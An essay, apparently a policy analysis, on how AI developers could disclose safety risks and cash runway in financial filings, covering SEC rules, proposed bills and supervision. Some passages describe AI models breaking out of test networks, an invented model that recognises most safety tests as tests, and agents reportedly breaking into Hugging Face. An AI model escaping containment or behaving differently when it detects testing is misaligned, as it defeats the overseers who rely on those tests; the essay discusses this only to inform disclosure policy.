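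In Britain, private limited companies must file accounts each year at Companies House, the public register, where anyone can read them online for free. The deadline is normally nine months after the end of the company's financial year. If the same rule applied to OpenAI, its 2025 accounts would have been due by the end of September 2026. Small companies can leave out their profit and loss account, but larger ones must include it and describe their principal risks and uncertainties in a strategic report.

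Google DeepMind's main British company, DeepMind Technologies, files under these rules. Its 2019 accounts reported a loss of £477 million and showed that another Alphabet company had waived £1.1 billion of its debt. Its 2020 accounts reported revenue of £826 million and a profit of £44 million, but the revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, so the profit depended on what the group chose to pay. Outsiders could see from these accounts how much support DeepMind had received, but how long its money would last still depended on how long Alphabet wanted to keep funding it.

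France also requires private companies to file annual accounts with the registry of the local commercial court. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of language models, is a more informative example than DeepMind because it has no parent company to pay its bills. A small French company can ask the registry to keep its profit and loss account private, and Mistral probably qualified for this in 2023, its first year. By 2025, when it raised €1.7 billion, it had too many employees and too much money to qualify.

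Mistral's accounts can still be many months old by the time anyone reads them, because a French company has six months to get its shareholders' approval and then at least another month to file. Large companies must also write a management report covering their main risks. Unlisted companies don't have to file it, but they must make it available to anyone who asks.

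## Can safety uncertainty be stated in numbers and in management's own voice?

A developer can already put numbers on some safety-relevant uncertainties, for example by measuring how long a training run stood idle or estimating how often a safeguard fails. But experts disagree so much about the chance of a catastrophe that a single figure would mislead readers. Existing disclosure rules offer models for presenting estimates. Listed American companies must quantify some financial risks, and British boards must say how far ahead they have assessed their company's prospects.

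### What can a developer count, estimate or only debate?

| Quantity | How well a developer can know it | What readers need alongside the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days a training run stood idle for safety reasons | Can count it | The reason and the cost per day |
| Incidents that reached outside systems | Can count those it finds | How many records it searched |
| Share of AI agents' work that it monitors | Can count it | What counts as monitoring |
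| Safety staff and computing | Can count them | What counts as safety work, and the company's totals |
| Chance that a safeguard fails | Can estimate it | The number of tests and a range |
| Extra damage from criminals using a model | Can estimate it very roughly | Every assumption, and who can use the model |
| Chance of a catastrophe | Experts disagree | Whom the company asked, and how far apart their answers were |

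Developers already publish counts of this kind when customers want them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised its new models would have 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, but the article gives no figure for how often. Anthropic presumably measured its interventions to make that promise, so it could give investors the totals too.

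Some counts mean little without the number of test runs behind them. Anthropic found its three break-ins in 141,000 test runs. A competitor that found one break-in in 5,000 runs would have a lower count but about nine times the rate.

The chance that a safeguard fails takes more work, because a developer has to infer it from a limited number of tests. Suppose a model doesn't break out of its closed environment in any of 300 tests. If it had a chance p of breaking out each time, the chance of seeing no break-outs would be:

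(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails at a rate of p, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so a developer that sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But if the model recognised 270 of the tests as tests, only the other 30 are good evidence, and the limit rises to about 10%. Both limits assume that the tests resemble real use and don't all miss the same kind of failure.

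*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could turn test results into an estimate of added harm. The developer measures how long people need to get around the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. Suppose an attack takes a novice 1,000 hours to prepare without the model and 300 with it, and getting around the safeguards takes another 500. If 10 people a year would spend 1,000 hours, 16 would spend 800 and 60 would spend 300, releasing the model adds 6 attempts a year with safeguards and 50 without them. The developer can measure the hours in tests but has to guess how many people would spend them.

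The risk from biological weapons is even harder to estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, average deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

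New evidence can narrow such estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw the results of a laboratory trial that tested how much access to AI helped people. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. A developer could likewise tell its investors which result would change its estimates.

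There is much less agreement about whether AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

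Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can depend as much on how the word is defined as on what the experts believe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The panel's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so its figures can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

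A risk figure also needs a time period and a description of how people will use the model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updated risk estimates, defines AI risk as the average harm expected over a stated period and stresses that this risk isn't a fixed property of a model. The same model could be fairly safe with 100 approved users and dangerous with 100 million anonymous ones.

### Two models of damage from cyberattacks

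Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each estimate multiplies four inputs:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Modest increases in two inputs can have a large combined effect. For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million of damage, the total damage is $200 million a year. If AI lets each group make 25 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage doubles to $400 million.

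To find out how AI changes the inputs, the researchers linked them to scores on two tests of hacking ability. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how ransomware attacks on small businesses would change if a model could complete particular tasks. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

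With the AI available in late 2025, estimated damage rose for seven of the nine kinds of attack. It fell for government espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but the researchers attribute part of the drop to the AI estimator's ranges, which were narrower than those in the no-AI comparison.

The ranges were very wide. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The humans' average was above the middle half of their results because a few very high possibilities pulled it up. An investor who saw only the average would get a poor idea of what the experts thought most likely.

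Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that the figures are worth publishing because experts can then see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may not realise that one expects 100 attackers and the other 10,000.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also considers who can use the model. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its evidence of what AI can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model released before 2026 had completed it.

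They calculate that keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to such a model to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of damage a year. If the baseline cost of cybercrime is only $100 billion, a public release would add about $13 billion, and access could be as high as 7.5%.

The result depends on the researchers' own assumptions, such as how much each kind of restriction reduces access, and they call it illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number. Their $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total.

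Even so, outsiders can ask about a specific figure like 1.5%. A developer that limits a dangerous model to approved customers could report how often its identity checks let the wrong person through and how often users get past its monitoring. Readers could then judge whether 1.5% is plausible.

### What do existing rules ask managers to quantify?

The SEC's *Disclosure of Accounting Policies for Derivative Financial Instruments* (1997) created Item 305 of Regulation S-K, which requires many listed companies to quantify their market risk. This is the risk of losing money when interest rates, exchange rates or the prices of commodities and shares change. EY (2010) explains that companies can choose among three formats:

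- A table gives the value of the company's loans, investments and similar contracts, with the terms that determine future cash flows. It might show $4 billion of debt due in 2027 and $6 billion in 2029.
- A sensitivity analysis estimates the loss from a hypothetical change. If the interest rate on that $10 billion of debt can vary, a rise of one percentage point would cost the company $100 million a year.
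- Value at risk estimates a loss that the company will exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. The company might report a 5% chance of losing more than $300 million in a quarter.

A developer could describe safety delays in three ways. It could list every halt of the past year with its length and cause, calculate the cost of each extra week of delay, or estimate, for example, a 5% chance that halts will cost more than $4 billion over the coming year. The list would need no forecasting, while the probability estimate would need a lot of judgement.

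Companies are harder to compare when they choose their own formats, and *SEC Market Risk Disclosures Enhancing Comparability* warns that analysts may struggle to use figures that rest on different formats and assumptions. It shows that analysts can calculate the other two measures from the table, using the same assumptions for every company. This is a good reason to ask AI developers for the counts even if they also publish their own estimates.

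Item 305 doesn't require managers to say how long they expect the company to last, but the viability statement in the UK Corporate Governance Code comes closer. IAS Plus' *Going Concern* quotes the provision, under which a board explains how it assessed the company's prospects, over what period, and why it chose that period. The directors also state whether they reasonably expect the company to meet its liabilities over that period, and draw attention to their assumptions where necessary. Companies that don't follow the provision have to explain why. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, proposed streamlining the statement in 2023 but later dropped the idea.

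When viability statements were new, Board Agenda's *Viability statements three things that matter* (2015) predicted that most companies would choose a period of three to five years and test themselves against "severe but plausible scenarios". In annual reports quoted by ticker.app, one board chose three years and another chose ten.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's investors would have learned more from a three-year statement than from Hong Kong's twelve-month one, because it would have covered the steep rise in commitments after the first year. But a board that reasonably expects the company to meet its liabilities doesn't have to say by how small a margin. Readers would learn more if the board gave both the period and a sensitivity analysis, such as how far revenue could fall before the company ran out of money.

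### A safety delay in three versions

The following examples use the invented developer whose model broke out of a test network. The first could appear in almost any technology company's risk factors:

> We may delay the training or release of our products for safety, security or other reasons. Any such delay could harm our business, financial condition and results of operations.

The second describes what happened but leaves out the numbers:

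> One of our models broke out of a test network this spring, and we stopped our largest training run while we investigated. We have closed the route the model used, but we do not know why it broke out. We are still paying for computing capacity we cannot use, and the model will reach customers later than we planned.

In the third, managers say what they know, what they expect and what would change their minds:

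> We stopped our largest training run on 2 March after the model broke out of a test network. We expect the six weeks to 13 April to cost about $1.3 billion, made up of $0.6 billion for computing capacity that we will have to buy again and $0.7 billion of revenue that we would have earned from the finished model. We think there is about an 80% chance that the whole halt will last between 8 and 16 weeks and cost between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion. A six-month halt is unlikely but possible, and would cost about $5.6 billion. These figures assume that we cannot use the idle chips for other work and that no existing customers leave. We have closed the route the model used, but we do not know why it broke out. It did not break out in 300 further tests, but it appeared to recognise 270 of them as tests. The other 30 are too few to rule out a break-out rate of up to 10%. We plan to restart after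 the model passes 300 tests that it does not appear to recognise. If it breaks out by another route, we will withdraw these estimates.

The third version commits managers to statements that readers can check later. If the halt lasts 20 weeks, the developer's range was wrong. One miss proves little, because managers gave themselves a 20% chance of missing. But if the developer publishes 20 such ranges, about 16 should contain the result. If only 10 do, its managers are too sure of themselves.

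The example doesn't give a probability that the finished model will cause a catastrophe. To address that, managers could say that they had asked ten senior staff, whose answers ranged from below 1% to 20%, and explain the main reason for the disagreement. Readers would learn that the company's experts were divided, without getting an average that perhaps none of them believed.

### Runway in three versions

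For runway, the same developer also has the computing contract that adds $1 billion a month to its costs from July. The boilerplate is familiar:

> We may need additional capital to support our operations, and it may not be available on acceptable terms or at all.

A specific version without numbers would explain why it needs the money:

> We spend more cash than we receive, and our computing bill will rise sharply when a new contract begins this summer. Unless our revenue grows, we will have to raise money or cut spending to meet our obligations next year.

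With numbers, managers could write:

> At 31 December we had $24 billion in cash. We expect it to last 15 months, until the end of March next year. We currently pay out $3 billion a month and receive $2 billion, and a computing contract will add $1 billion a month to our costs from July. This estimate assumes that revenue stays level and we raise no new money. We think there is about an 80% chance that revenue will average within 25% of its current level, in which case our cash would last between 12 and 20 months. Losing our largest customer, which provides 10% of our revenue, would reduce the 15-month estimate to about 13.5 months. A six-month halt to our largest training run would reduce the 15-month estimate by a little over a month, because we would have to buy more computing capacity to finish the run. We have not counted a $4 billion bank credit line, which would add about two months.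 We plan to start raising money in September. If we cannot raise enough by December, we expect to cut the computing we use for new models first.

Investors can see how small a fall in revenue would bring the shortfall into the going-concern assessment period. They can also replace management's assumptions with their own, because the cash, costs and revenue are disclosed.

### Do specific disclosures inform readers?

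Research on ordinary companies suggests that specific disclosures inform investors. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used a computer program to measure how much of a company's risk factors consisted of specific details such as names, dates and amounts of money. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, after controlling for many other differences between companies. A stronger reaction, whether positive or negative, suggests that investors learned something they could use. Analysts also seemed better able to assess the risks of the underlying business when the risk factors were more specific.

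The study shows a correlation, and its measure of specificity counts place names as well as percentages. So it more clearly supports moving from the first version of each example to the second than from the second to the third.

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, studied how much companies changed their management's discussion from year to year. Share prices moved more when the text had changed more, but analysts didn't adjust their earnings forecasts accordingly. Over time, the discussions became longer but changed less each year, and the market's response weakened. Investors would probably also respond weakly to an AI developer that copies last year's warnings into this year's report, however alarming the warnings are.

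The most direct evidence on required numbers comes from Item 305. Linsmeier and colleagues (2002) studied trading in companies' shares before and after the companies began publishing the market-risk figures it requires. Afterwards, trading volume responded less to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices. The researchers attribute this to less uncertainty and disagreement among investors about what those changes meant for each company. Investors could apply the new figures immediately because interest rates are public and change every day, but they have no comparable public measure of how well an AI safeguard is working.

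Standard risk factors can also be informative. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors and devoted more space to the kinds of risk they faced, and that investors' assessments reflected this information. Investors may therefore learn something from the length and emphasis of Anthropic's 93 pages, even where the wording is vague.

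### Objections to publishing numbers

The first objection is false precision. Readers may treat "a 3% chance" as a measurement even if it began as a guess, and the disagreement between the human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study shows how unreliable such guesses can be. Giving a range and its assumptions reduces this problem. Using a phrase such as "very low" doesn't avoid it, because readers can't see how large the uncertainty is. The objection still seems right for the chance of a catastrophe, because a single number in a securities filing would look far more reliable than the evidence behind it. It hardly applies to the number of days that a training run stood idle.

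Developers could also game the figures. A company can report fewer incidents by searching fewer records, or raise the share of work it monitors by counting a quick automated scan. Even Anthropic's 85% fall in interventions could mean that its safeguards had become more accurate, more lenient or both. Fixing definitions in advance and publishing the number of records searched would help. Anterola and colleagues recommend setting the number of trials, the test setup and the amount of computing power beforehand, since models succeed more often with more computing power. They also want developers to report ranges. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so a developer could make a model look safer or more dangerous by choosing when to stop testing.

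Lawyers will worry more about liability. If the halt estimated at 16 weeks lasts 30, investors may sue. Accurate counts of past events add little to this risk because they aren't forecasts. Estimates carry more risk, especially in a prospectus for an initial public offering, which the usual safe harbour doesn't cover. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Managers who disclose that their model recognised 270 of 300 tests as tests are therefore in a better position than managers who report only that it passed all 300.

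*The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that a listed company's risk factors may also help to shield its forecasts. For market risk, Item 305 extends the safe harbour to all types of companies and transactions, including initial public offerings. Safety estimates have no such protection, so a cautious company preparing to list has a reason to leave them out.

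The last objection is that attackers could use the information. If a developer reports that getting around its safeguards takes 40 hours, a criminal who has already spent 35 has a reason to continue. Disclosing which safeguard failed before fixing it would be worse. Developers can mostly avoid these problems by publishing totals and broad ranges, waiting to describe a flaw until they have fixed it, and giving officials the details in confidence. Very little in the sample disclosures would help an attacker. The cost of a halt, the number of tests and the date when the cash runs out would be more useful to competitors. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors write less specific risk factors. A developer that cites security for withholding a figure should therefore be able to explain how an attacker would use it.

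## Which rules could require such disclosure?

A developer could voluntarily publish its halts, test results and runway in as much detail as the sample disclosures, but its competitors could read this information without publishing their own. A rule would require all of them to disclose the same kinds of information. The table compares five ways to impose this requirement in the United States.

| Route | What it could require | Whom it would reach | Who could adopt it | Main weakness |
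| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC guidance on existing rules | Applying management's discussion to halts, inconclusive tests and computing contracts | Companies that file reports with the SEC | The SEC or its staff, without a formal rulemaking | It can't add duties, and companies can respond with boilerplate |
| A new disclosure item | Set figures, such as idle days, incidents, cash and commitments by year | The same companies, or only the AI developers among them | The SEC, after public comment | Opponents can challenge it in court, and a later SEC can repeal it |
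| Prompt reporting of events | A short report within days of a halt, break-in or loan default | The same companies | The SEC or Congress | Early facts are often incomplete |
| A statute triggered by size | Safety reports, and accounts if lawmakers want them | Large developers, listed or private | Congress; states for safety reports | It needs political agreement, and its thresholds can miss companies |
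| Bank-style supervision | Confidential stress tests and wind-down plans | Developers that the law covers | Congress | The public sees little and must trust the supervisor |

### SEC guidance

The SEC can issue guidance on how its existing rules apply to a new subject. In 2010, it described when those rules could require companies to discuss climate change, for example because a new emissions law would raise their costs. It did the same for cybersecurity in 2018. For AI, it could add an example like the one about three waste sites in its 1989 guidance. The new example could describe a developer whose main model has passed a safety test that the developer's managers don't trust.

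The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure on 4 December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose. The committee wanted companies to define AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report their material uses of it. A draft quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) would have put this guidance into four existing items of Regulation S-K, including management's discussion. Fourteen members voted in favour, two against, and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

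The recommendation is aimed more at companies that use AI than at companies that build it. A bank that replaced its call centre with a chatbot would describe the effect on its business. But none of those three requests would make a developer explain a failed safeguard or say how long its cash will last.

SEC chairman Atkins rejected the recommendation before the Investor Advisory Committee had voted on it. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that existing rules already inform investors about AI and warned against detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Caroline Crenshaw, then a commissioner, called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). Atkins repeated his position in March 2026, saying that "disclosure checklists" were no substitute for disclosure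 based on materiality, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

Atkins is right that existing rules already cover much of this, including the hypothetical developer's six-week halt. But that also supports issuing guidance, which would add no requirements and would help managers see which existing rules apply to them.

Guidance has little effect if regulators don't follow up on it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SEC staff sent companies more than 41,000 comment letters between January 2014 and August 2017, of which only 14 concerned climate disclosure.

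*Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, proposes starting with staff guidance on AI and moving to more targeted requirements as people understand the technology better. Cybersecurity disclosure followed this path, but it took twelve years to get from staff guidance in 2011 to a rule in 2023, more than twice as long as Anthropic took to go from founding to listing.

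### A new disclosure item

The 2023 cybersecurity rule requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks and how their boards oversee that work. A company can easily fill this description with standard wording. The SEC's rules for oil and gas producers are a better model for disclosing numbers, because they attach probabilities to an uncertain quantity. If a producer uses probabilities to estimate its "proved" reserves, it must have at least a 90% chance of recovering that amount or more. It may also report larger amounts that it has at least a 50% or 10% chance of recovering.

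An AI rule could set similar probability levels for reporting safety delays. A developer might report a 90% chance of losing at least 10 days of training in the coming year, a 50% chance of losing at least 40, and a 10% chance of losing at least 120. Investors could compare developers because every developer would use the same levels. However, developers have had only a few long halts to learn from, far fewer than the many thousands of wells geologists have drilled.

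Anyone can petition the SEC for a rule, and several people did so for AI in 2026. Candace Arthur, a restructuring lawyer, asked in February for disclosure of AI governance and risks modelled on the cybersecurity rule, according to Empty Set LLC's *Public Comment on SEC Petition for Rulemaking 4-882* (2026), which supports her. Other petitions deal with money:

- Lee (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disaggregated Disclosure of Cloud Revenue*, wants separate figures for cloud revenue and unrealised gains that come from AI companies with close commercial ties to the company reporting them. Outsiders could then see part of what a private developer spends.
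- Gillis (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192*, asks for the age of AI computing equipment, how much companies use it, and how their results would change if it wore out sooner.
- A petition of 30 July, which appears in the SEC's public list, covers contractual commitments and credit support for computing infrastructure. It could help investors to compare arrangements like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's leases.

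The SEC is unlikely to grant such requests under Atkins, who wants to shorten Regulation S-K. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) was receptive to a "materiality overlay", which would let companies leave out information that a specific rule requires if it isn't material to them. The overlay could weaken a new AI item most at the largest companies. A $1.3 billion halt would equal only about 0.3% of revenue at a company with $400 billion in annual revenue, so its managers might omit even the number of idle days.

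Shareholders may also lose one way to ask for this information. A&O Shearman reports that in September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals to a vote through the company's voting documents. Investors in Alphabet and Meta have used the rule to request reports on AI risks.

### The climate rule and the limits of materiality

The SEC's 2024 climate rule shows how a detailed disclosure rule can fail. It would have required listed companies to report material climate risks and how they managed them, and larger companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions as well. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the rule has never taken effect. Opponents sued almost immediately, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024. After a change of administration, the SEC stopped defending it in March 2025 and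 proposed to rescind it in May 2026.

The SEC gave two independent reasons for rescinding its climate disclosure rules. It now believes it had no authority to adopt them and that they were bad policy. It objected to dozens of pages of requirements on a single subject for nearly all listed companies, "regardless of size, industry, or specific circumstances", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. A short rule for frontier AI developers alone would avoid much of that criticism. Cash and purchase commitments are also ordinary financial information, so a rule on disclosing how long a developer's money will last would be easier to defend than a rule on catastrophic risk.

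Requiring safety disclosure is harder to justify, because a danger to the public may not be material to investors. Atkins argues that to be material, information must at least help investors evaluate financial returns. That limits what the SEC is likely to require on its own, but Congress can order it to require more.

In 2010, Congress required listed mine operators to include safety violations and deaths in their SEC reports, even though the government already published mine safety records elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners were subject to the requirement with mines whose owners weren't. They found that it reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. So including safety information in financial reports can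 change how a company behaves even when the information is already public. However, these disclosures rely on records produced by mine inspectors, and AI has no equivalent inspectors yet.

### Reporting events within days

Listed companies must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days. These include a default that makes a material debt or lease obligation due early, so investors would quickly learn if Anthropic defaulted on a large lease and had to pay it early.

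The 2023 cybersecurity rule added a requirement to disclose incidents that a company judges to be material, but it covers only those that endanger the company's own systems or data. The theft of a model's weights could qualify. A break-in by the company's model into someone else's systems probably wouldn't, although the victim might have to report it if it was a listed company.

The mining law is again a closer precedent. An operator has four business days to report an order to clear a mine because of imminent danger, whether or not the order affects its finances. A similar AI rule could cover any safety halt to a large training run. Investors in the invented developer would then learn of its halt in the first week of March. Otherwise, they might wait until mid-May under quarterly reporting, a month after a six-week halt had ended, or until August under the SEC's proposal for half-yearly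 reports.

Prompt reporting has drawbacks. In 2023, a ransomware gang reported one of its own victims to the SEC for not disclosing the attack, to pressure the company. The cybersecurity rule lets the attorney general delay a report that would seriously threaten national security or public safety, but a May 2025 petition asks the SEC to rescind the prompt-reporting requirement. An AI rule could reduce the danger by requiring only the date, the type of event and whether it was continuing at first, and the cause once the developer had fixed the problem.

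### A law for private and listed developers

Developers might respond to heavier disclosure duties on public companies by staying private. Atkins says the number of American public companies has fallen by 40% over the past few decades, and he partly blames disclosure rules. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2020) attributes part of the fall to a 1996 law that made it easier to raise money privately. Lawmakers could therefore reduce the incentive to stay private by requiring more disclosure from large private companies instead of less from listed ones.

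dornamoini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, proposes adding triggers such as revenue, valuation or number of employees to Section 12(g), so that a large private developer would have to report publicly however few shareholders it had. Dornamoini thinks this wouldn't need a new statute, which seems too optimistic, because Congress wrote the shareholder limits into the law.

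However, the SEC could probably change how it counts shareholders. If it counted the people behind investment vehicles, the developer in the earlier example would have 3,900 shareholders instead of 910, well over the limit.

Dornamoini considers securities law the wrong tool for AI safety. Two bills in Congress would instead cover developers based on computing power, money or both. The first, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has support from both parties. It would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report on each new model they release, and to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

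The bill would also require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years to publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the government a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Private developers would have to tell the government about every owner with a stake of 5% or more, while listed developers would have to name only owners with at least 50%.

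These further duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a developer with billions of dollars but no product could avoid them. Its investors have particular reason to ask how long its cash will last, because it has no revenue. The bill's transparency and reporting section doesn't require any developer to disclose its cash, net burn or purchase commitments. Congress could fix this by requiring a short financial statement from every developer that meets the spending test, whatever its revenue.

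The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That incident began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

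A federal law could also weaken state ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas including risk transparency and incident reporting. According to a 19 November summary from co-sponsor Lori Trahan, the bill would keep state laws that offer more protection, but the sponsors had not yet published bill text to that effect. Whether state laws survive matters because the bill bans knowingly false statements only in model reports, while California's ban covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk wherever it makes them.

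Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need 290 and 67 to override a presidential veto if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. The SEC route also depends on the president, who chooses the agency's chair.

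### Free speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts generally allow rules that require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products or services, but are much stricter about rules that make companies express an opinion.

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a rule about minerals that might finance armed groups in central Africa. The rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held, by two votes to one, that requiring this statement was unconstitutional because it forced companies to accept moral blame for a war. Companies still had to investigate where their minerals came from and report the facts.

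*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states found that these parts of the law were probably unconstitutional because they made companies reveal their opinions on politically contested subjects.

Requiring a developer to disclose its cash balance, idle days and number of break-ins looks fairly safe under both rulings. A compulsory label such as "dangerous to humanity" looks much like the minerals label. Requiring managers to state the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe falls in between, because they could argue that it forces them to take a side in a public dispute. Item 303 has long required managers to say what they expect, but only about their own company's finances. Lawmakers could reduce the legal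 risk by requiring the facts and making the estimate optional, as it is for oil producers to report their less certain reserves.

### Supervision and wind-down plans

Banking supervisors look at confidential records, test whether a bank could survive a crisis and can require it to hold more capital. An AI supervisor could test the invented developer, including its new computing contract, against a one-third fall in revenue combined with a six-month halt. Its cash would last a little over 10 months instead of 15. The developer would need about $4.6 billion more to last 12 months in that test.

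The supervisor could also require a plan for closing down safely. Large American banks must write such plans, known as living wills, and publish only part of them. A developer would need to explain who would keep the service running while hospitals and other customers found a replacement, who would guard the weights, and who would keep monitoring for misuse after most of the staff had left. In bankruptcy, managers or a trustee normally try to raise as much money as possible for creditors, so without a plan, the weights of a dangerous model might go to the highest bidder, even if the buyer had weak safeguards.

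A safe closure costs money, so it has to begin before the cash runs out. If the invented developer needed three months to close, and its costs and revenue stayed the same meanwhile, it would have to start after 12 months, with $6 billion left, rather than after 15. Nuclear power companies face a similar problem with old reactors. They must report at least every two years on the money they have set aside to dismantle their reactors, whether or not their shares are listed.

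Congress would have to pass a law before American regulators could extend bank supervision to AI developers, because the council that can place large non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision can choose only mainly financial ones. Lenders might also assume that the government would rescue any developer it supervised this closely, and lend to it too freely.

### Could disclosing a short runway make it shorter?

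A company that announces it may run out of money can frighten away the people it depends on. Suppose the invented developer discloses its 15-month runway, customers who provide 20% of its revenue leave at once, and a supplier demands a $3 billion deposit. Its cash would then last just over 11 months, even though the 15-month estimate was correct when the developer disclosed it.

Banks are far more exposed to this problem, which is one reason supervisors keep their ratings and many of their findings confidential. Depositors can withdraw their money immediately, but a bank can't make its borrowers repay as quickly, so even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect others to withdraw. Supervisors also believe banks will be more open with them about problems if their answers stay private.

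Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, two days after it disclosed a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day, roughly a quarter of its deposits. But earlier secrecy had not protected the bank either. The Federal Reserve's review found 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, which depositors and shareholders could not see. If they had known earlier, some might have demanded changes while the bank still had time to make them.

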